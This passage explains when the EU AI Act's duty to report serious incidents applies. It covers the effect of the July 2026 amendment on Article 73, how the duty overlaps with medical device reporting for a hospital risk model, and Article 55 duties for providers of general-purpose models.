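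The start date of this duty is less clear. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave it as August 2026. The amendment of July 2026 then postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Under *Article 113* as amended, those rules start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as do the duties on human oversight. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains this duty (Article 73), but the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define them apply. This is an inference from the text, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the Commission has not yet published its final guidance.

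If the hospital's risk model is legally a medical device, the reporting rules for devices cover harm to patients, and Article 73 then covers only breaches of fundamental rights (activeMind.legal's *Article 73* reproduces the relevant paragraphs). The supplier of the hospital's language model may also have to report serious incidents, because Article 55 requires this of providers of the general-purpose models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

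The 15-day reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so a provider that never looks for silent failures may never have to report one. The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), could at least show how long a failure stayed hidden. It has fields for the dates when the incident occurred, when it was detected and when the manufacturer realised it had to report.
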